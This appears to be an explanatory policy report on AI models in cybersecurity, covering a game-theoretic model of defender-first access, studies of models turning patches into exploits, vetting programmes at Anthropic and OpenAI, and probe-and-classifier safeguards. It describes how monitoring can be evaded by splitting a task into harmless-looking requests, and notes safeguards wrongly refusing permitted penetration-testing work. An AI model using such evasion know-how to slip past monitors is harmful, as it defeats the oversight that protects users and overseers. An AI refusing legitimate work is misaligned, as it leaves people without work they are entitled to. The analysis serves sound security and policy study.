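A patch protects users only once they install it. Suppose that a ninth of users install it in each of the nine rounds after it ships, and that the average times are exact. If both sides have the good tools, the attacker can hit every user for three rounds, and then a shrinking share of them for nine more. The total exposure equals 7.5 rounds in which nobody has the patch. If only the defender has the good tools, a third of users already have the patch when the attacker is ready, and the total exposure equals 2 such rounds.

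If both sides have the poor tools, the total is 10.5 rounds. In this example, giving everyone better tools would therefore help somewhat, but giving them to the defender first would help much more.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues modeled this kind of race as a mathematical game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window, the number of rounds in which the defender has a new AI model while the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero means public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, in which neither side gets the new model.

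The attacker and the defender then compete for 48 rounds, each representing a week. In every round, each of them can take one action on one flaw. The attacker can also get an exploit without searching for a flaw, by waiting for the defender to ship a patch and comparing the old software with the new to work out what the patch fixed.

An AI model has five capability rates, each of which is the chance that it completes a particular step in one round.

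| Step | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (both sides) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit (attacker) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit (attacker) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch (defender) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch (defender) | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An attacker who uses an exploit does 1 unit of damage per round while nobody has the patch. After the patch ships, the share of users who have installed it rises by 0.11 per round and the damage falls in proportion, so an attack three rounds after shipping does about 0.67 units of damage.

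Landolt and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, which means starting at the end. In the last round, no action can affect anything later, so they can work out the best move for each side in every possible situation, and how much damage follows. In the round before, each player weighs the immediate damage against what the next situation is worth. Repeating this back to the first round gives the damage to expect if both sides play as well as possible. They do this for every window the developer could choose, and then pick the window with the highest payoff for the developer:

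*developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round × number of rounds the attacker waits)*

The defender's welfare is a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each action. The penalty for delay is 0.05 per round, so a week of delay counts against the developer as much as a twentieth of a week of attacks on unprotected users.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two contested flaws, the best window of defender-only access is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduces attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. If the attacker never got the new model, the improvement in welfare would be 3.75, so the first 24 weeks bring most of the benefit. After that, the drawbacks of delay outweigh the added benefit of waiting longer.

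At these capability rates, the order of access can determine whether a patch or an exploit comes first. Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw in the same week. If both have Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after 7.1 rounds on average, and the defender ships a patch after 10.2. Under an embargo, both have Opus 4.6, and the attacker still finishes first, after 11.7 rounds to the defender's 13.2. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the patch ships after 10.2 rounds, before the exploit at 11.7.

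Mythos Preview almost doubles the chance of building an exploit in a given week, but raises the chance of writing a patch by less than a third. Giving it to both attackers and defenders therefore widens the attackers' lead.

But equal tools do not always favour the attacker. With GPT-4o on both sides, the patch ships after an average of 34.7 rounds and the exploit takes 39.3, because GPT-4o is poor at building exploits. The outcome depends on how hard each step is as well as the number of steps. In the game, as both sides advance from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare improves slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, even though attacks become more frequent.

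### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Nobody has measured how likely an AI model is to complete each of these steps in a week, so Landolt and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.1, estimate it while playing five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each "expert" read published test results and gave its own estimates. To see how much the answer depended on these estimates, the researchers drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four successive model releases, using the spread between the experts as the range of error. Giving defenders the new model early was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and most often for Mythos Preview.

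One model played all five roles, so their estimates probably share many of the same mistakes, and the real uncertainty is likely larger than the spread between those estimates. The 80% to 95% figure is how often early access wins if the estimates are roughly right, not the probability that it is the right policy.

There is even less evidence for the cost of delay, because developers do not publish what waiting costs them. Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which the best early-access window is longer than zero but shorter than the whole game, so their choice helped produce a moderate window. For the release of Mythos Preview, early access was the best choice at every cost they examined, but its best length varied with the cost. The length also rose with the number of flaws, from 12 rounds for one flaw to 24 for two. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, but the calculation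 becomes too large beyond three.

Other assumptions make the head start more secure than it would be in reality. In the game, attackers get neither the new model nor anything like it until the window closes, but a leak or a rival's release could end a real window at any time. The game also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and that the developer counts every loss to the defender as its own. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer might choose a shorter window than would be best for society, because it bears the cost of delay while other people suffer most of the attacks.

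The game is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for the 168-day figure. Its main result depends on patching taking longer than attacking when the tools are good, which few people in computer security would dispute. The 168-day figure depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

### Slow installation and attackers who study patches

In the game, every user has the patch nine weeks after it ships. Landolt and colleagues based this on a report that the software industry takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. But if 63 days is the average and users install the patch at a steady pace, the last of them install it after about 18 weeks.

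Many organisations never finish patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers data on 13,000 organisations from before the recent surge in AI-assisted research on flaws. These organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43.

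Defenders gain less from finishing first when users are slow to install patches. At the rates in the game, a defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch about 11 days before an attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit, but only about a sixth of users have installed the patch by the time the exploit is ready.

The patch can also help the attacker. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly AI models can turn a patch into an exploit. (An N-day is a public flaw that many users have not yet patched.) Several of Anthropic's models were given 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the finished update, and for these patches the median gap was 19 days. An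 attacker with Mythos Preview could have had that first exploit 18 days before any user could install the fix.

Windows patches are harder to turn into exploits because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still succeeded with 8 of 21. These exploits gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine and cost an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and does not force a restart until day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any machine received the patch.

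As in the earlier Firefox test, the exploits ran outside the full browser, and the Windows attacks required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. A criminal would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, these experiments suggest that the game understates the gap between the two models. The game's rates for turning a patch into an exploit are 0.29 for Mythos Preview and 0.17 for Opus 4.6, while in the Firefox test Mythos Preview succeeded with eight patches and Opus 4.6 with one. A wider gap would make it more useful to keep Mythos Preview from attackers while users install patches.

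It also makes the end of the window more dangerous. Once attackers have the model, they can study every patch that defenders released during the window and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A developer deciding when to widen access therefore has to allow time for users to install patches as well as for defenders to write them. For Firefox, this might add weeks. Factory control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on one supplier for updates, so some would still be exposed after any window a developer is likely to choose.

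Patches can even reveal flaws that they do not fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper about organisations that update slowly, describes a case in which Microsoft announced a patch for a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Nobody was thought to be exploiting that flaw, but days later Chinese state hackers began attacking a similar one that had no patch.

Some attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch comes out. The average covers only flaws that attackers do exploit, and a few very early attacks could pull it down. Once an attack has begun, finding the flaw sooner can only cut the attack short. Mosk found some evidence that early access helps with such flaws. Zero-days became rarer among the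 disclosed flaws of firms with Mythos Preview, though his data do not show whether users installed the fixes.

### When defenders find more flaws than they can fix

A head start is useful only if defenders can turn discoveries into patches. By 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Checking reports takes time, and Carlini and colleagues did not want to send maintainers more than they could handle. The quality of the reports was not the main problem, since security experts who checked 198 of them for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

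Pesoli and colleagues argue that when flaws become easier to find, the shortage will be of people to check reports, review patches and ship new versions. They divide the work of fixing flaws into generating reports, checking them, proving that a flaw matters, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and released. AI models make the first step much easier, but that may change the total effort very little.

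Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws at $10 each, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. If 200 of the flaws are real, they cost $550 each to find. If the model were free, they would still cost $500 each, and neither figure includes writing a patch. The review burden is worst for open-source projects, where a few maintainers, some of them volunteers, may have to check every report.

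AI can help with the later steps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Outside the contest, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer who will be responsible for it for years. Still, in Landolt and colleagues' game, the rates for writing and testing patches affect the damage more than any other rate. A developer might therefore help defenders more by paying for tests and reviewers than by giving them a model that finds more flaws.

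The bottleneck can also shift from patching back to discovery. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, where new ones arrive as defenders find and patch old ones, while the number of attackers grows. In one version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In a numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the slower step, and the growth in attackers outpaces it. Early access to an AI model that is good at finding flaws would help most in that situation, and least where many reports are already waiting for a maintainer.

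### Differential access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and notes that the answer depends partly on who gets access to models. Differential access is the policy of managing that access to favour defenders. Its proponents criticise developers for asking mainly how criminals could misuse an ability, without asking which defenders need it and whether they could use it safely. They distinguish three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

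| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest abilities, or ones already available in open-weight models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Nobody can prevent misuse |
| Manage access | Medium to high risk | Different users get different abilities, depending on their role and security | Checks are slow and complicated, and small organisations may lose out |
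| Deny by default | The highest risk, such as giving ordinary criminals the abilities of a state | A few carefully checked defenders | Most defenders go without |

A model can be weak at one kind of attack and excellent at another, so proponents of giving defenders access first would base decisions about access on the model's most dangerous ability. Even under the strictest approach, they want some defenders to have access. If a developer kept a powerful model from everyone and a foreign government then stole it or built its own, defenders would face kinds of attacks they had never been able to prepare for.

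In these terms, Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was close to deny by default, while OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra was managed access.

Differential access can also take account of the wide differences in ability among defenders, which the simple picture of a race leaves out. Hospitals, schools and water companies are frequent targets, but few of them have staff who could search software for unknown flaws, and they usually cannot change the software they buy. Giving them Mythos Preview might therefore achieve little, but giving it to the makers of their operating systems could protect any of them that install the updates. This is a good reason to start with large software companies, though doing so also favours organisations that are already rich and well defended.

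### Biology

The argument applies poorly to biological weapons. When the maintainers of OpenBSD fix a flaw, an attacker who finds it later can't use it against any machine that has installed the patch. But a scientist who used an AI model to work out how to make a virus more contagious would leave people as vulnerable as before, and would create dangerous knowledge that had to be kept secret.

For a disease, the nearest thing to a software patch is a vaccine or a drug. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials were in use by that December, which was exceptionally fast. Making and distributing billions of doses took much longer, and some people refused them. If defenders need years to develop a treatment and get it to everyone, 24 extra weeks would help them much less than they would help a software company.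 Someone designing a new weapon could also choose a disease that existing vaccines don't cover.

Attackers are slower in biology as well. They have to grow, test and spread a real organism, and a language model can only advise them on that. They may also need to buy materials, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Better screening works rather like a software patch, because it closes a route to everyone once suppliers adopt it. Giving trusted researchers a model early to look for gaps in screening would follow the same reasoning as giving Mythos Preview to browser makers.

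In biology, however, the main argument for vetted access is that it lets scientists use a model for medical research without giving the same help to people who want to make weapons. This argument does not depend on defenders acting before attackers do, so it does not imply a date when the restriction should end. Details of a software flaw become fairly harmless once users have installed the patch, but instructions for making a weapon can stay dangerous indefinitely. One model can be capable in both areas, as the Mythos models are. Even after defenders have had enough time to repair their software, the developer may still need to keep the model's knowledge of biological weapons from the public.

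## How partners are chosen and what each level of access allows

A developer that wants to give defenders a model before attackers get one has to tell the two groups apart, but their requests are often identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may want either to fix them or to exploit them. Developers therefore also look at who is asking, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked the users itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now also run trusted-access programmes, which check applicants against published conditions.

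### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in April with twelve named participants, including Anthropic, and more than 40 unnamed ones. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

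This criterion depends on how many people rely on a partner's code, which may have little to do with the partner's size. A small nonprofit could qualify if its code runs inside thousands of products, while a large hospital group that buys all its software might not. Many of the partners added in June maintain code that governments and other organisations around the world use. Others came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

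An outsider could not use the criterion to predict who gets access. Anthropic gave no method for estimating how many people an attack would affect, and the figure of 100 million applies to most but not all of the partners it chose, so it is not a minimum. Anthropic said it had consulted the US government, existing partners and open-source maintainers before the expansion.

Anthropic promised its partners a total of up to $100 million in usage credits, which matter more to an open-source foundation than to Apple. It separately gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

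Each organisation in the June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, because anyone who broke into a partner's systems might also get into its Claude account. *Anthropic’s $100M Security Credits Power Glasswing*, a blog post by AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, reports that participants sign terms banning the development of exploits for attack. Such a ban can't cover every exploit, because Anthropic lists penetration testing among the uses of Mythos Preview, and penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

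Anthropic could pick two hundred organisations by hand. But it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, so it needed an application system.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level, which reduced the safeguards on some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three levels and added Mythos 5.1, and later Mythos 5.2. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences.

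| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, writing rules to detect intruders, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
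| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations that test systemically important infrastructure |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of relevant experience | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| User limit | None by default for organisations; one for an individual | 75 | 25 |
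| Security controls | Multi-factor login; weekly replacement of API keys | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at times of high demand | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |
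| Banned uses | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with a stated malicious purpose | The same | The same |

The level of access depends more on how closely the work resembles a real attack than on how important the organisation is. A company that runs a power grid would normally get Defense Access, because it can do most of the work of protecting the grid without attacking it.

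Several of the security controls deal with stolen logins. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use the account. Replacing the key every week limits how long a thief can use it. A phishing-resistant login uses something like a hardware key that works only on the genuine website, so an employee cannot give it away on a fake one. Anthropic plans to require this kind of login for Defense Access too from 15 December 2026, and to stop accepting long-lived API keys. Its rules for Red Team Access are inconsistent, because the list of requirements includes replacing API keys weekly, while the setup instructions include a step for administrators to turn them off.

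Anthropic requires stronger evidence of an applicant's experience than of their security controls. For experience, it wants links to public registries or other independent sources, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It takes the applicant's word for controls such as background checks, though its software enforces some others, including the limits on API keys.

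### A small testing firm applies

Larkfield, a hypothetical firm with six employees, breaks into its clients' networks with their permission and reports how it got in. It wants Claude to help write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

Larkfield already pays for Anthropic's Team plan, which allows only Defense Access, so it opens an account on Claude Console, the service for using the models through an API. An account administrator applies for the whole firm. She shows a government photo ID, perhaps takes a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

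A testing firm can usually prove its experience with one credential in its own name. This could be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, full membership of an international forum of security teams called FIRST, or the authority to assign catalogue numbers to new flaws. Larkfield has none of these, so it has to meet all the conditions on a longer list for smaller firms:

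- Its business registration is at least a year old.
- It publishes information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security.
- It can supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

If the first review finishes on schedule, Larkfield gets Defense Access after two days and keeps it while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. It can then analyse malware with fewer interruptions, but it can't develop exploits for a penetration test. The decision on Red Team Access should take two weeks. If Anthropic refuses, Larkfield can apply again after seven days.

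After approval, the administrator still has to create a separate workspace, add the testers named in the application and turn on access for them. Every administrator of the firm's account counts towards the limit of 75 users, which hardly matters to Larkfield but could matter to a larger firm. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

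Larkfield still can't use the model for its clients. Its approval covers work on its own systems and independent bug hunting, which is a small part of what a testing firm does. For client work, it needs a separate approval to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. Larkfield's staff would operate the model, and clients would receive only finished work the staff had reviewed. To apply, Larkfield explains how the service would run and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. This review takes about another week. If Larkfield waits for Red Team Access before applying, and Anthropic meets its targets, client work can begin after about three weeks.

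Even then, Claude will sometimes refuse permitted work because its safeguards still wrongly flag some of it as misuse. It also won't carry out a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops responding, even if the client asks for one.

A criminal group could try to pass as a firm like Larkfield by registering a company, putting up a website and waiting a year. Finding two certified testers and producing convincing client documents would be harder, and somebody would have to show Anthropic their face and passport. These checks should stop most casual impostors. They would do less against a foreign intelligence service, which can afford to set up a real testing company with real clients. Certifications don't help much here because they show that people are skilled at attacking computers, not that they are honest.

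### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check faced fewer obstacles when they used OpenAI's models for security work. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders.

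A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued for clear, objective criteria, which it hoped to apply automatically, and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

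In practice, OpenAI's approvals have been less automatic, especially for the most powerful models. It initially gave only a limited group of vetted companies and researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first model it trained specifically for the programme. Its current help page says it considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which takes judgement to assess. Paying customers are not guaranteed approval.

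OpenAI has since opened a series of these models:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who can use it | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Customers at the highest levels of Trusted Access | Refuses less, and can analyse compiled software without its source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | At first, selected defenders of critical infrastructure; now only customers with existing approval | Refuses less, with little intended gain in skill |
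| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Refuses less, with extra training in finding flaws and building exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Finds and exploits more flaws, with training to stay within the scope of a test |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked the ordinary GPT-5.5 for an exploit, it refused and offered to help detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

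OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider set of security products, in May. In August, after security staff had complained about refusals, the company divided access into two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, at each level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

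Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model, and Sol's training still made it refuse. OpenAI built this test from high-risk requests, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence, but it suggests that a penetration tester would gain little from Blue for the riskiest part of the job. Blue also helped little in November, when GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused every task in a test of remote attacks and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

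Blue also does less with newer models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra only for users whose organisation also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra, users need Red itself. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, so most independent researchers get the newest models with the same safeguards as everyone else. Anthropic, which began with a much shorter list of users, now lets individuals apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2. Neither company lets individuals apply for the level meant for offensive testing.

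Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who join OpenAI's programme go through a government ID check and the kind of identity checks that banks make on new customers. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed key. Anyone who does not use one loses the extra access but keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account.

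Organisations also accept a contract. Under the terms on OpenAI's application form, the customer guarantees that its answers are true and promises to report any important change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has misused an account. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks necessary, without a refund. If the customer breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. These terms give a company with money and a reputation to lose a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they are much less of a deterrent to a criminal using a shell company.

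A separate version for governments permits only defensive work, so an agency with legal authority to hack foreign computers may not use it to do so. In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

### Results without direct access

A developer can also help organisations that lack the staff to use an unguarded model themselves. In August, Anthropic began letting companies on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. The customer chooses what code to scan and gets a list of findings, but can't ask Mythos 5 for anything else. A person must approve each patch.

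Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

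This arrangement blocks requests for exploits better than it blocks the search for flaws. A list of flaws in widely used software is valuable to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, but ownership is hard to check because anyone can copy an open-source project into a private folder.

Security companies need Anthropic's approval for each such product they offer through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic currently accepts only products that are for defensive work and do not let customers direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

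### Life sciences

OpenAI has built a similar system for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its ordinary models for legitimate biological work. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do. For more advanced research, they can request GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind to a limited group on 16 April 2026 and opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, companies need a business or enterprise agreement, and laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan. As with Daybreak, a subscription alone does not give access. Through its Rosalind Biodefense scheme, OpenAI also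 pays for access for some trusted developers building pandemic defences.

These programmes vet institutions, whereas a lone security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue. The difference is defensible because much useful security research comes from individuals with just a laptop, while most serious biology happens in laboratories that already have safety rules and someone responsible for enforcing them. But an institution's reputation is weaker evidence about each scientist who works there, and OpenAI has to rely partly on the institution to supervise them.

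Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the safeguards on hacking, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access is still subject to the ordinary safeguards on biology. This makes sense because a firm's record in testing networks is no evidence that it should get help with biological viruses.

### Data retention and monitoring

Approved users give up some privacy in return for access. Anthropic normally requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, its staff must also be able to review anything the automated checks flag. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models, does not yet support this review, so its customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the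 data on cloud servers they control.

Retention is a problem for a firm like Larkfield. Its requests may describe vulnerabilities in a client's network that the client hasn't fixed yet, and its contract with the client may forbid it to share them. If a developer stored such requests from many firms, attackers would have good reason to steal the collection.

OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, meaning it does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. In April it warned that users of its more permissive models might not get this option, particularly if they reached the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who they are. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention.

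Monitoring is harder without stored records, because an attacker can split a job into requests that might each look harmless, such as mapping a network, explaining how a login system works and writing a short script. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only what type of suspicious activity the system has found. Organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set this system up.

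The type of activity may not be enough to identify misuse by an approved user. A testing firm that the system reports for building exploits is doing what OpenAI approved it to do. OpenAI would have to know whose computers the exploits are for to tell whether the firm is also committing a crime. The firm can choose to share its records to clear this up, but a dishonest firm can invent a story or share only some of them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms.

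### What vetting cannot show

OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for Trusted Access that the checks will not prevent all misuse. One reason is that they are based on an applicant's past. A tester with a clean record can later take a bribe, or quit after an argument and keep a copy of an exploit. Both companies can withdraw access, but only after they notice a problem.

Developers approve a person or an organisation, not a particular target. When a tester asks the model to break into a website, the request looks the same whether or not the site's owner has agreed. Anthropic makes in-house red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. They confirm this when they apply, before most of the tests have been planned, and Anthropic cannot tell from it which systems they will later attack. OpenAI has said that broader access will require more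 confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

Vetting does not stop a thief who uses an approved user's account. Hardware keys and short-lived API keys make theft harder, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. These measures help little if an attacker has taken control of a tester's own computer, because the requests then come from the tester's machine after a genuine login. Anthropic's requirement that red teams use company-controlled devices should make this less likely, but a security firm that holds other organisations' secrets is an unusually attractive target.

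These failures become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that each approved account independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen or misused in a year. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one failure is about 5%. With 5,000 accounts, it is over 99%, and the developer should expect about five failures. If better checks cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, a programme with 200,000 accounts would still have about 20 failures a year. Even Project Glasswing is larger than its list of partners suggests, because one organisation can have hundreds of people using the model. A developer that wants to reach most defenders therefore has to plan for some bad users and stolen accounts, and the harm they do depends largely on how quickly its monitoring finds them.

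## One model in two versions: guarded for the public, unguarded for vetted users

Developers can't vet the millions of people who use AI models for ordinary work, and hardly any of those people want to break into computers. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available, it withheld the model from these ordinary users as well as from people who wanted exploits. On 9 June it restricted only some of a model's abilities, by releasing one new model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has identical weights but some of those safeguards off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the same price for both, less than half that of Mythos Preview.

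Mythos 5 still has some safeguards. The partners in Project Glasswing got it without the safeguards on hacking. Anthropic planned to lift the safeguards on biology and chemistry for selected biologists but keep those on hacking.

An earlier safeguards plan from Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers, and OpenAI had been loosening safeguards for approved security staff since February. The new step was to rely on such safeguards to give the public a model of the class that Anthropic had two months earlier called too dangerous for general release.

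### How a request passes through Fable 5

Suppose a programmer using Anthropic's app asks Fable 5 to speed up a database search. Nothing looks suspicious, and Fable 5 answers. She then asks for an exploit for a flaw in a web server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes what happens next:

1. A probe, a small program that reads the numbers Fable 5 computes while it processes a conversation, flags the request. The probe screens all traffic.
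2. The flagged conversation goes to a safeguard classifier, a separate language model trained for this job. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.
3. If they block the request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead. The app tells the programmer which model she is now talking to.
4. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too.

By default, a blocked request to Fable 5 through the API fails with a stated reason. The program's developer can choose to have another model answer such requests instead.

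Using two stages probably saves computation, because the probe reuses numbers that Fable 5 has already produced, whereas a second language model has to process the conversation separately. The system also checks throughout a conversation. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some work before it was blocked.

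Anthropic's hacking tests consistently triggered the classifiers, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. Without them, the underlying model would give far more help. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

The choice of substitute therefore matters. In November, Fable 5.2 sent blocked biology requests to Opus 5 but still sent blocked hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic likely kept the older model for hacking requests because Opus 5, without safeguards, built full exploits in 52.4% of attempts at the same Firefox test.

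### What the classifiers block

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's hacking classifiers to stop. The list divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
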